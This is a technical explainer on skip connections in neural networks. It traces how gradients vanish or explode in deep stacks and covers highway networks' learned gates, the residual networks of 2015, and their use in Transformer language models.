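# Identity shortcuts in deep networks, from highway networks to the residual stream of language models

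## Why deep stacks of layers are hard to train

An identity shortcut is a connection in a neural network that adds a layer's unchanged input to its output. If the layer computes F(x) from its input x, the next layer receives x + F(x). Nearly every large network now in use has such connections, including the Transformers behind language models. They spread after 2015, when researchers first used them to train networks of a hundred layers and more. Because the shortcut already passes x to the next layer, F only has to supply a change to x. How small that change is, and how much of its input a layer preserves, depends on the network's design.

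A shortcut, or skip connection, is any path that takes a layer's input around the layer and combines it with the output. It may have weights or a gate. An identity shortcut has no weights, gate or scaling. The learned function F is the residual branch, and the branch together with its shortcut is a residual block. The difficulty of training deep stacks first appears in plain networks, which have no shortcuts.

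### Layers, gradients and the product of Jacobians

A layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and outputs another. Each of its nodes computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function called the activation function. In symbols, y = φ(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the layer's weights. The sigmoid activation maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without an activation function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a bias, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

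Training aims to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. In classification, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its derivative, usually using the gradient averaged over a small batch of examples. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute all these derivatives in one sweep from the output back to the input.

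*Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (Tarnowski, Warchoł and colleagues, 2018) splits the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight in an early layer into three factors. The first is the response of that layer's output to the weight, the second is the response of the network's output to that layer's output, and the third is the response of the loss to the network's output. Only the second factor grows more complicated with depth. It is a product of Jacobians, one for every layer between the weight and the output. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and then applies an activation function, the Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes.

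Suppose each Jacobian acts like a single number, the layer's gain. A gain of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.005 of its original size after 50 layers (0.9⁵⁰) and about 0.00003 after 100. This is the vanishing gradient, and it means the early layers hardly learn. A gain of 1.1 multiplies the gradient by about 117 after 50 layers and about 14,000 after 100. This is the exploding gradient, and a single update can then move the weights far from useful values.

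Sepp Hochreiter analysed the effect in his 1991 thesis, for networks that process sequences. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, restated the argument for the sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds 0.25. A weight must therefore exceed 4 in absolute value before an error signal can pass through one unit without shrinking. Larger weights don't help, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed more generally that the gradient must vanish exponentially if the steepest slope of the activation function is γ and the weight matrix stretches every vector by less than 1/γ. Above that bound, the gradient can explode but doesn't have to. They proposed controlling explosions by scaling the gradient down whenever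 its length passes a threshold, but vanishing has no equally simple fix.

In practice, Jacobians stretch some directions and shrink others, by factors called singular values. These can vary widely even when their average is near 1. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington (2017) studied a stronger condition, dynamical isometry, in which all singular values of the product of the layers' Jacobians are near 1. Networks that met this condition learned orders of magnitude faster than networks that did not. Plain ReLU networks cannot meet it, while plain sigmoidal networks can only if their initial weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve the lengths of vectors.

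### What the identity term does to the product

The Jacobian of x + F(x) is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J the Jacobian of the branch. For two blocks the product is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

Fifty blocks give 2⁵⁰ terms, one for each way of choosing between the shortcut and the branch in each block. The first term, I, carries the gradient from output to input without shrinking it. A plain network with the same branches would have only the last term, which takes the branch in every block.

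In the single-number case, if every branch has a slope of 0.1 in absolute value, fifty layers of a plain network reduce the gradient to 10⁻⁵⁰ of its original size. With shortcuts, each layer instead multiplies the gradient by 1.1 or 0.9, depending on the sign of the slope. The product over fifty layers is about 0.78 with 25 slopes of each sign, but 117 again if all the slopes are positive. The identity term therefore removes the usual cause of vanishing gradients but still allows them to explode. A slope near −1 would also cancel the identity and make the gradient vanish again. Small branch slopes limit both effects. If they are at most 0.02 in absolute value, the product over fifty blocks stays between about 0.36 and 2.7, whatever their signs.

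Tarnowski and colleagues worked this out for full matrices. If the variance of the initial weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of shortcuts, the singular values of the whole product cluster around 1 for any of the usual activation functions. The derivation assumes unlimited width and depth, but simulations matched it with only 10 layers of 500 nodes. The result covers only the network before training, so whether the branches stay small as the weights change has to be measured.

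### Initialisation and normalisation

Other remedies existed before shortcuts were introduced. One was variance-preserving initialisation, which sets the variance of the random starting weights so that a signal's variance stays about the same from layer to layer. A node that sums n inputs multiplies the variance by n times the variance of its weights, so that product should equal 1. Glorot and Bengio (2010) pointed out in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* that the customary choice gave one third. Their scheme raised the average singular value of a layer's Jacobian from about 0.5 to about 0.8 in tanh networks. ReLU discards half of a symmetric signal, so He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) doubled the weight variance to 2/n in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Both schemes could train a 22-layer network, but at 30 layers training stalled completely with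 the older scheme and converged with the corrected one.

That difference comes from a factor of two in variance that compounds with each layer. But initialisation sets only the initial weights, and Glorot and Bengio saw the trend in gradient size across layers reverse soon after training began.

Even so, very deep networks can be trained without shortcuts if their starting weights or activation functions are chosen carefully. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) trained plain image networks of 10,000 layers by choosing the starting weights carefully. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) reshaped the activation function instead, and its deep plain networks came close to the accuracy of residual networks of the same width and depth. Shortcuts still help because they make both choices much less delicate.

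Batch normalisation goes further than initialisation by correcting the signal throughout training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, took each feature separately, computed its mean μ and variance σ² over the examples in the current batch, and replaced x with

γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned, so the layer can restore the original scale if that works best. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so the output for one example no longer depends on the other examples in its batch. With this method, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a steadier distribution of each layer's inputs, and also noted that the method makes gradients less dependent on the scale of the weights. But in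 the residual-network experiments later in 2015, training error still rose with depth in plain networks that used the method.

Layer normalisation uses the same formula but takes the mean and variance over the features of a single example, so the result does not depend on the batch. In a language model, it normalises the vector at each position of the text separately. It also discards the absolute scale of the activations, a side effect that Ioffe and Szegedy had criticised in earlier methods based on single examples. Doubling a vector's length barely changes its normalised version. Losing the scale matters a good deal in a network that keeps adding to a running sum, and so does whether the normalisation is inside the residual branch or on the shortcut path.

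### The Transformer layer

The Transformer, introduced by Google researchers in 2017, is the standard architecture for language models. It represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with one vector per token. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens available to it, based on how well their contents match, and forms a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with an activation function between them.

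Each sublayer is a residual branch with its own shortcut. Ignoring normalisation, a layer computes u = x + Attention(x) and then y = u + FeedForward(u), so a model of 48 layers performs 96 additions. The residual stream is the running sum that the shortcuts carry through the network, and each branch takes its input from it and adds its output back. A branch's relative contribution is the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the stream vector it adds to.

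### The image benchmarks

Much of the evidence from before the Transformer consists of error rates on a few public image datasets. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. The ImageNet classification task uses larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

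Error is the percentage of images that the network labels incorrectly. Random guessing would give an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. Papers often report two figures for ImageNet. Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among its five best guesses. A 14-layer ReLU network that He and colleagues trained had a top-1 error of 33.8% and a top-5 error of 13.3%. Their best combination of several models had a top-5 error of 4.94%, slightly below the 5.1% then reported for a human.

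A rise in training error means that the optimiser has failed to find weights that fit the training images. A rise in test error, which is measured on images held back from training, may instead mean that the network has memorised its training set.

### Shortcuts before 2015

Connections that bypass a layer are about as old as layered networks. Frank Rosenblatt described a three-layer perceptron, an early type of neural network, with skip connections in 1961, and in 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock linked every layer of a network to all later ones. In the simplest arrangement, a matrix C connects the input directly to the output, giving y = A f(Bx) + Cx. The direct path models the linear part of the task, and the hidden layer models the rest.

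*Deep Learning Made Easier by Linear Transformations in Perceptrons* (Raiko, Valpola and LeCun, 2012) made that division of labour explicit. It transformed the output of each hidden node so that its mean and average slope were both zero, and used separate shortcuts to model the linear part. Changing a node's function in this way need not change what the network computes, because adjusting the shortcut weights C can compensate exactly, as the follow-up paper *Pushing Stochastic Gradient towards Second-Order Methods* (2013) explains. The transformation was meant to keep different weights from modelling the same thing, and it made plain gradient descent competitive in speed with more elaborate methods. The networks had two to five hidden layers, and their shortcuts had learned weights, so they did not yet carry an unchanged copy of the input.

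It was already present, though, in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every step of a sequence and feed its output back in at the next step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what a unit connected to itself would need for its error signal to stay constant over time. Its slope times its self-connection weight must equal 1 at every step, and the simplest solution is a linear unit with a fixed weight of 1.0. That unit became the core of long short-term memory, or LSTM. Its state s follows

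s(t) = s(t − 1) + i(t) · g(t),

where g(t) is the new content and i(t) is an input gate, a learned value between 0 and 1 that decides how much of it to let in. A second gate controls access to the stored value. LSTM networks learned dependencies across more than 1,000 time steps. The bare sum had a weakness that its inventors recognised at once: if the additions mostly have the same sign, the state drifts to large values, the squashing function that reads it out goes flat, and the gradient vanishes after all.

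A later version added a forget gate f(t), which multiplies the old state and lets the network clear its memory. *Residual LSTM* (2017), a paper on speech recognition, writes the cell as c(t) = f(t) · c(t − 1) + i(t) · tanh(…), with the new content inside the tanh. But the gate can also shrink the gradient, which is multiplied by f(t) at each step along the direct path. If the gate stays at 0.9 for 50 steps, about 0.005 of the gradient along that path remains.

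Copying a recurrent network once per time step and connecting the copies in sequence produces a feed-forward network with as many layers as the sequence has steps. Pascanu and colleagues derive their gradient product from this unrolled form. Unlike an ordinary deep network, it uses the same weights in every layer and receives new input at each one. If each layer instead has its own weights and only the bottom layer receives input, the LSTM update can be applied across layers, with each layer keeping a gated share of what the layer below produced and adding a gated share of something new. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) took this approach in *Training Very Deep Networks*. Their pilot experiments used a block that closely resembled an unrolled LSTM, which they then reduced to a much simpler layer with a single learned gate.

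## Highway networks: learned gates that carry the input forward

The simplified layer computes two functions of its input x. H(x) is an ordinary layer, and T(x) is the transform gate, which supplies one value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector. The output is

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x)),

where the dots mean multiplication entry by entry. The factor 1 − T(x) is the carry gate. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, a workshop abstract, introduced the design and named it after the paths along which information crosses many layers unimpeded. In its general form the carry gate has weights of its own. Tying it to the transform gate saves those weights and turns the output into a weighted average of the old value and the new one.

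Each entry of a highway layer's output y is a weighted average of the matching entries of x and H(x), so it cannot drift the way the sum in the first LSTM could. If H ends in a tanh and the first values lie between −1 and 1, all later values do too, at any depth. However, every layer whose gate is even slightly open shrinks the input it carries forward. The formula also requires x, H(x) and T(x) to have the same length, so Srivastava and colleagues put a plain layer wherever the width had to change.

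### The copying limit and the transforming limit

If every gate value is 0, then y = x and the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix I. If every gate value is 1, then y = H(x) and the Jacobian is that of a plain layer. In between, the product rule gives

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = Tᵢ · ∂Hᵢ/∂xⱼ + (1 − Tᵢ) · δᵢⱼ + (Hᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂Tᵢ/∂xⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the plain layer's Jacobian scaled by the gate, and the second is the carry path. The third appears because the gate itself depends on x. It contains the slope of the sigmoid, T(1 − T), and so disappears at both limits.

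One conference reviewer of the full paper by Srivastava and colleagues objected to the limiting Jacobians because a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1. The difference is minor for a single layer, where a gate of 0.018 puts 0.982 on the Jacobian's diagonal instead of 1, but it compounds over many layers.

The gate also affects how fast the layer learns, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient at y by T before passing it to H. At T = 0.018, H's weights get 1.8% of the gradient they would get with the gate fully open. The gate receives the gradient multiplied by H − x, so gradient descent opens it when moving the output from x towards H would lower the loss.

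Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, rearranged the formula as

y = x + T(x) · (H(x) − x).

A highway layer is then a residual block whose branch is F = T(H − x). If H(x) and x have the same length and point in unrelated directions, H − x is about 1.4 times as long as x. With a uniform gate of 0.018, the branch's output is about 2.5% as long as x.

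### Why a negative bias makes a new network copy

The transform gate is T(x) = σ(Wx + b), where σ is the sigmoid and b the gate bias. Before training, the weights W are random with mean zero, so Wx is scattered around zero and the gate is near σ(b). A bias of 0 would give gates of about 0.5, and the carry paths of 49 layers would then pass on 0.5⁴⁹ of the input, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. A bias of −4 gives gates of about 0.018, so each layer carries 98.2% of its input, and the carry paths alone pass on 0.982⁴⁹ of the original input through 49 layers, about 41%. The carry paths scale the gradient by the same factor during backpropagation.

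Srivastava and colleagues suggested biases of −1, −2 and −3 for convolutional highway networks of about 10, 20 and 30 layers. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image.) The table lists these values alongside the −4 they used in a network with 49 highway layers.

| Initial bias | Gate | Highway layers | Input surviving by the carry path |
|---|---|---|---|
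| −1 | 0.269 | 10 | 4% |
| −2 | 0.119 | 20 | 8% |
| −3 | 0.047 | 30 | 23% |
| −4 | 0.018 | 49 | 41% |

So the suggested biases more than offset the extra depth, and deeper networks start out closer to copying their input. But these biases are only loose guides. Another of the 49-layer stacks trained well from a bias of −2, which leaves just 0.2% of the input on the carry path, because that path is only one of many routes through the network.

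The same formula describes a gated recurrent network if time steps replace layers. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, interpreted 1/T as the network's forgetting time and recommended a bias of −ln(N − 1) for a memory of about N steps. A bias of −4 gives a forgetting time of about 55 steps. Applied to layers, their rule would give biases of −2.2, −2.9 and −3.4 for depths of 10, 20 and 30, all lower than the suggested values.

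The reviewer who objected to the Jacobians also disliked having to set the bias by depth, and asked for a plot of performance against the bias's initial value. The published paper has no such plot but includes advice to tune the bias. Shallower networks seem to tolerate a wide range of initial biases. Lu and Renals (2016), in *Small-footprint Highway Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, gave their gates no bias and still trained networks of 10 and 15 layers from random weights. Plain networks of the same width and depth did not converge in the same software without layer-by-layer pretraining.

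Another reviewer asked what gates offer over initializing each layer's weight matrix to the identity plus a little noise. Such a layer also starts out nearly copying its input, but the copy has to pass through the activation function, and ReLU would set its negative entries to zero. The same weights must also both preserve the input and change it, so every update to the transformation disturbs the copy. A highway layer separates copying from transforming, and it can copy one input while transforming another.

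### Ten to a hundred layers on MNIST

To test whether gates remove the difficulty of training deep networks, Srivastava and colleagues trained highway and plain networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on the MNIST digits. The first layer of every network was plain, and the rest were of the type being tested. A highway layer needs a second weight matrix for its gates, so to keep the parameter counts nearly equal, they used 50 blocks per highway layer (a block is one entry of H with its gate) and 71 units per plain layer. This gave 5,100 parameters per highway layer and 5,112 per plain layer.

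They tried 100 random combinations of settings for both kinds of network, varying the learning rate and its decay, the momentum, and the activation function (ReLU or tanh). For highway networks, they also varied the gate bias from −1 to −10. The plain networks started with variance-preserving weights, so they were not a weak baseline for 2015.

Plain networks of 10 and 20 layers reached a mean training loss below 0.0001, but the loss rose sharply at 50 and 100 layers. Highway networks performed about as well at 50 and 100 layers as at 10 and 20. At 100 layers, their loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's. They also converged faster, and in pilot runs training did not stall even beyond 1,000 layers.

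These are training losses, so they don't measure accuracy on new images. The 100-layer highway network only matches the 10-layer one, so the extra layers did not hurt training but did not improve it either. The lack of improvement is perhaps unsurprising on a task as easy as MNIST.

### Accuracy on CIFAR and the comparison with FitNets

At the time, one way to train thin, deep networks was to use a second network as a teacher. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) first trained part of a thin student network to reproduce an intermediate layer of a shallower teacher, a target they called a hint. They then trained the whole student with help from the teacher's output probabilities. Their 19-layer student reached 91.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same architecture reached 88.2% with deep supervision, which attaches extra training targets to every layer. When limited to about 250,000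 parameters, they could not train networks deeper than five layers by ordinary backpropagation.

Srivastava and colleagues built highway versions of two of these students and trained them in a single stage, without a teacher.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitNet teacher | 5 | 9 million | 90.18% |
| FitNet A | 11 | 250,000 | 89.01% |
| Highway A | 11 | 236,000 | 89.18% |
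| FitNet B | 19 | 2.5 million | 91.61% |
| Highway B | 19 | 2.3 million | 92.46% |
| Highway C | 32 | 1.25 million | 91.20% |

The 92.46% is the best of five runs, which had a mean of 92.28%, still above FitNet B. The 32-layer network beat the teacher with about a seventh as many parameters. It scored below the 19-layer highway network but had only about half as many parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size.

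A further highway network, with a convolutional output stage, reached 92.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 67.76% on CIFAR-100 (means of 92.31% and 67.61%). This was slightly below the best earlier CIFAR-10 result in the comparison, 92.75%, and more than a percentage point above the best for CIFAR-100, 66.29%. The training settings were not retuned for these runs.

### What the trained gates do

A negative bias guarantees copying only at the start of training. To see how the biases changed during training, Srivastava and colleagues examined their best networks with 50 hidden layers, one trained on MNIST from an initial gate bias of −2 and one on CIFAR-100 from −4. Most of the biases fell further, though the researchers had expected them to rise.

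In the CIFAR-100 network, the early layers had the most negative biases, but their gates were also the most active on average, so the negative biases had not closed them permanently. A gate opens when Wx outweighs the bias, so a very negative bias combined with large weights can keep it shut for most images and open it for a few. The gate values for a single image fit this explanation. Very few gates were open at once, especially on CIFAR-100, but most showed some activity when averaged over all training images, because different blocks were active for different images.

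The same gate can be both "active on average" and "not active", though one reviewer thought the first phrase must be a slip for the second. A gate that opens fully for one image in ten averages 0.1, which is low, but far above the average of a gate that never opens.

Plots of the block outputs at each layer show the copying directly. Most of the 50 values stayed constant over many layers, forming long stripes. Most of the change happened in about the first 15 layers on MNIST and the first 40 on CIFAR-100. The plots cover only one randomly chosen image per network, so they don't establish how common this behaviour is.

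The average gate activity also varied with the class of the image. For the digits 0 and 7, it differed substantially from the overall average within the first 15 layers. For two CIFAR-100 classes, the differences were sparser and spread through the whole network. The gates had learned to vary the weighting of old and new content with the input, whereas a fixed shortcut uses the same weighting for every image.

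Greff and colleagues offered an explanation for why so much copying would be useful. Suppose x already holds an estimate of some feature and H(x) is a second estimate of the same feature. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives H the weight

T = V(x) / (V(x) + V(H)),

where V is the variance of each estimate's error. This is the highway formula, with a gate that opens wider as the new estimate becomes more reliable. A starting bias of −4 then amounts to assuming that a new layer's estimate has about 55 times the error variance of the one it receives. The derivation shows that gating would be sensible under those assumptions. Whether H in a trained highway network really estimates the same feature as x is a separate question, and they tested their assumption only on a residual network.

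### Switching off one layer at a time

Because the transform gates start almost closed, many layers may never do anything, and a 50-layer network would then effectively be a shallow one. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by lesioning. They set all the transform gates in one layer of a trained network to 0, so that the layer copied its input exactly, and measured the loss on the full training set. They repeated this for each layer.

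"Training Very Deep Networks" reports the effect of removing single layers from two trained highway networks, each with 50 hidden layers. In the MNIST network, removing any of the early layers raised the loss significantly, but removing one of layers 15 to 45 had almost no effect. The paper concludes that about 60% of the layers did not learn to contribute. In the CIFAR-100 network, removing any one of roughly the first 40 layers noticeably damaged performance, which suggests that the harder task used more of the layers.

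This lesion test shows only that the network can do without any one layer while the others remain. If two layers duplicate each other's work, each would seem unnecessary in the test, but removing both could hurt performance. Such duplication is unlikely to be the main explanation on MNIST, because the stripes show that the block outputs had mostly stopped changing after layer 15.

They answered the objection by pointing out that deep, narrow highway networks matched or beat wide, shallow maxout networks (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums), which would have been impossible if the layers computed nothing useful. They also counted idle layers as an advantage, since lesioning reveals how much depth a task needs. The accuracies support the first argument for the 19- and 32-layer networks on CIFAR-10. That argument does not apply to the idle MNIST layers, which can be defended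 only on the grounds that they do not reduce accuracy. Those layers still require computation, because the network evaluates H and T in every layer even when the layer only copies its input.

*What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce computation in pretrained language models by adding a learned gate to each attention and feed-forward branch. The identity shortcut is unchanged. The gate biases start at +5, which gives gates of about 0.993, so the model initially behaves almost as before. A penalty then pushes the gates towards zero during further training. At each layer, the tokens with the lowest gate values skip the branch and keep their current vectors.

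With a Llama model of about a billion parameters, average accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks fell only from 23.5% to 22.1% when the method saved 15% of the computation. Skipping tokens at random reduced accuracy to 1.7%. The gates evidently identify computation that the model can do without, but the training itself lowered accuracy, since the model without gates scored 31.0%.

### Where gates help and where plain addition does as well

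Setting both gates to 1 turns the general highway formula into x + H(x), the residual block. This similarity later led to a dispute over credit, and it also allows researchers to test what the gates add. Lu and Renals did so for speech recognition, using a 10-layer network with separate transform and carry gates. The word error rate was 27.2% with both gates, 27.5% with only the carry gate, and 27.6% with only the transform gate, which leaves no shortcut. These differences are small, but the network trained considerably more slowly without the carry gate, which suggests that the shortcut mainly sped up learning.

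On ImageNet, Greff and colleagues compared 50-layer highway and residual networks with about the same number of parameters. Averaged over three runs, top-5 error was 7.53% for the highway network and 7.17% for the residual one. A variant with an extra ReLU in H narrowed the gap to 0.12 points. They started the gate biases at −1 and did not need to tune them. This was partly a response to *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), in which a gated version of a 110-layer network did worse than the ungated one and depended heavily on the bias. Greff and colleagues attributed that result to gates that used a single image position while H used a neighbourhood.

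The gates made a large difference in one language model, which built a vector for each word from its characters, passed it through two highway layers, and fed the result to an LSTM that predicted the next word. Perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next word (lower is better), was 79.1 with highway layers, 92.6 with a single plain layer and 91.3 with four residual layers. Gating only the shortcut gave 79.2, while gating only H gave 82.9. With so few layers, vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the difference. The shortcut gate lets a layer erase an old value before writing a new one, whereas a residual layer has to produce the old value's exact negative to remove it.

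In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) wanted a Transformer to leave a value unchanged until it was needed. They added a "copy gate" that used the highway formula, with an initial bias of −3, and trained the model to apply chains of up to five lookup functions. On chains of nine or ten functions, written in the order of execution, the gate raised accuracy from 23% to 99%. With the order reversed, accuracy stayed at 19% until they also changed how the model handled positions. The gate handled the timing, but the model still had to find the right values to combine.

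A recent Transformer design also uses a form of highway layer, but with a fixed gate instead of a learned one. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) multiplied the shortcut by L, the total number of attention and feed-forward sublayers, and normalised the sum after each addition. Because the normalisation removes overall scale, this is equivalent to a highway layer with its gate fixed at 1/(L + 1). With 1,024 sublayers, the gate is about 0.001, which corresponds to a gate bias of −6.9. Their model of that depth averaged 60.9 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for a standard design with an unscaled shortcut. It also trained at a higher learning rate, which made the standard model unstable.

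## The 2015 residual network: adding the input back without a gate

In December 2015, seven months after the first highway paper, four researchers at Microsoft published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Their residual network, or ResNet, added each block's input to its output without a gate. It won that year's ImageNet competition.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" introduced the residual network to address a problem it called degradation, in which adding layers to a plain network beyond a certain depth raises its error even on the training images.

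### Degradation in plain networks

Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. Top-1 error on the validation images was 27.94% for the 18-layer network and 28.54% for the 34-layer one. The 34-layer network also had higher training error throughout training, so overfitting does not explain the gap.

Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, and training error again rose with depth. A plain network of 110 layers never got below 60% error. Srivastava and colleagues had already seen the same trend on MNIST, so it was not limited to one dataset or to convolutional layers.

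The result is odd because the deeper network can compute everything the shallower one can. Suppose someone trains the 18-layer network, copies its layers into a 34-layer network, and sets the 16 extra layers to output what they receive. The two networks then give identical outputs, so they have the same training error. The extra layers can do this even with ReLU, because their inputs have already passed through a ReLU and so are never negative. Some 34-layer network therefore fits the training set at least as well as the 18-layer one, but gradient descent did not find it, or anything equally good, in the time available.

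### What might cause it

He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. Their plain networks used batch normalisation after every convolution, which kept the variance of the forward signal above zero, and they checked that the backward gradients had "healthy norms". The 34-layer plain network also learned a good deal, reaching a top-5 error of 10.02%, not far from the 9.33% they measured for VGG-16, a well-known network from 2014. Training for three times as many iterations did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge at exponentially low rates, and left the reason to future work.

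*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) showed that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in plain networks with random weights. Adjusting the weight variance or the activation function cannot prevent this. After one training step, however, the gradients in different layers were much closer in size. Gradients could therefore look healthy during training even if they had exploded at the start. The theory assumes fully connected layers of unlimited width, so it may not describe a 34-layer convolutional network closely.

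A gradient can also have a reasonable size and still be a poor guide for training. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients in plain ReLU networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth grows, so knowing the gradient for one input reveals little about the gradient for a very similar input. Measuring gradient norms would not detect this effect, which is far weaker in residual networks. The paper left open how shattering affects training, so it is only a plausible cause of degradation.

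### The residual hypothesis

Let H(x) be the function that a few stacked layers ought to compute. In a plain network, the layers have to produce H(x) themselves. He and colleagues had them produce F(x) = H(x) − x, and then added x back:

y = F(x) + x.

Having the layers learn F = H − x instead of H hardly affects what the block can represent, since layers flexible enough to approximate H should also be able to approximate F. The hypothesis is that gradient descent finds F more easily.

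In the extreme case, a surplus layer has to copy its input. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output features has 36,864 weights. It copies its input most simply when the 64 weights linking each feature to itself at the centre of the filter equal 1 and the other 36,800 equal 0. The γ and β of batch normalisation then have to restore the scale and mean that the normalisation removed. In a plain network, training would have to bring every surplus layer close to these values from random weights, whereas a residual block copies its input whenever F is zero.

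Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that the optimiser could bring the branch's output to zero by shrinking its weights. In their own networks, the γ and β of the branch's last normalisation would have to shrink, because that normalisation would scale the output back up if only the convolution weights shrank. This is still far simpler than learning to copy the input, since there is only one γ and one β per feature.

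He et al. argued that a block's input x is a good starting point if the best function H(x) is closer to a copy of x than to zero, though they did not expect an exact copy to be best for most blocks. If the best function were 1.1x, for example, a plain layer would have to learn all of it, while a residual branch would only have to learn 0.1x. They compared this to multigrid methods for differential equations, which solve for the difference between a coarse solution and a finer one and converge much faster than standard solvers. The analogy makes the idea plausible, but experiments have to show whether image networks need functions close to a copy.

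Greff and colleagues made this assumption explicit. Learning −x to cancel an old value should be at least as hard as learning a copy, so the residual form should help only if blocks keep features more often than they replace them. Since it does help, they inferred that trained blocks usually stay close to their input. This evidence is indirect and doesn't measure how close they stay.

### Two-layer and bottleneck blocks

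The basic block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, each followed by batch normalisation, with a ReLU between them. With normalisation and biases omitted from the notation, the branch is F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x). The block adds x to the branch's output and applies a second ReLU to the sum. A one-layer branch would give W₁x + x, which is a linear layer with weights W₁ + I, and He and colleagues saw no advantage in it.

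Because of the second ReLU, the path from one block to the next is not a pure identity. If F(x) is zero, the block still copies x exactly, since x is never negative. But if F(x) is negative and larger in magnitude than x, the ReLU sets the sum to zero and the value of x is lost.

To limit computation in networks of 50 layers or more, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" uses a bottleneck block with three convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the features at a single image position, reduces 256 features to 64. A 3 × 3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1 × 1 convolution expands them back to 256. The three convolutions have 69,632 weights in total, compared with 73,728 for a basic block working on 64 features, so the residual stream is four times as wide with about the same number of weights.

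The identity shortcut saves especially many weights in this block. A learned matrix in its place would map 256 features to 256, adding 65,536 weights and nearly doubling the block's size.

### Where the dimensions change

Adding x to F(x) requires both to have the same shape. ResNets consist of stages, and at the start of each new stage the image's height and width halve while the number of features doubles. The 34-layer network has three such transitions. He et al. compared three ways of handling them, using zero padding or a learned projection Wₛ. With the projection, the block becomes y = F(x) + Wₛx.

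| 34-layer network | Shortcuts | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 28.54% | 10.02% |
| Option A | Identity, with zeros for the added features | 25.03% | 7.76% |
| Option B | Projections at the transitions, identity elsewhere | 24.52% | 7.46% |
| Option C | Projections in every block | 24.19% | 7.40% |

Under option A, the shortcut supplies only zeros for the added features, so the branch has to compute them without a starting value. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes option B's small advantage to this difference, and option C's further gain to the extra parameters in its thirteen additional projections. Option A removed 3.51 points of error, and going from A to C removed only 0.84 more. The paper's deeper ImageNet networks use option B.

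Option C also shows that a 34-layer network does not need shortcuts that pass x through unchanged, since it has none and still had the lowest error of the four. With only 16 blocks, the main argument for the identity shortcut was that it uses less computation and memory than a projection.

Even option A discards three quarters of the positions at a transition, because its shortcut takes only every second row and column of the image. The input to a stage can therefore pass through unchanged only as far as the end of that stage.

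### Results on ImageNet

Option A adds no parameters, so the residual networks had as many weights as the plain ones. At 18 layers, the two were about equally accurate, with top-1 errors of 27.88% for the residual network and 27.94% for the plain one, although the residual network converged faster. At 34 layers, the residual network's error was 25.03%, 3.51 points below the plain network's, and its training error was also considerably lower. Going from 18 to 34 layers reduced the residual network's error by 2.85 points, whereas it increased the plain network's.

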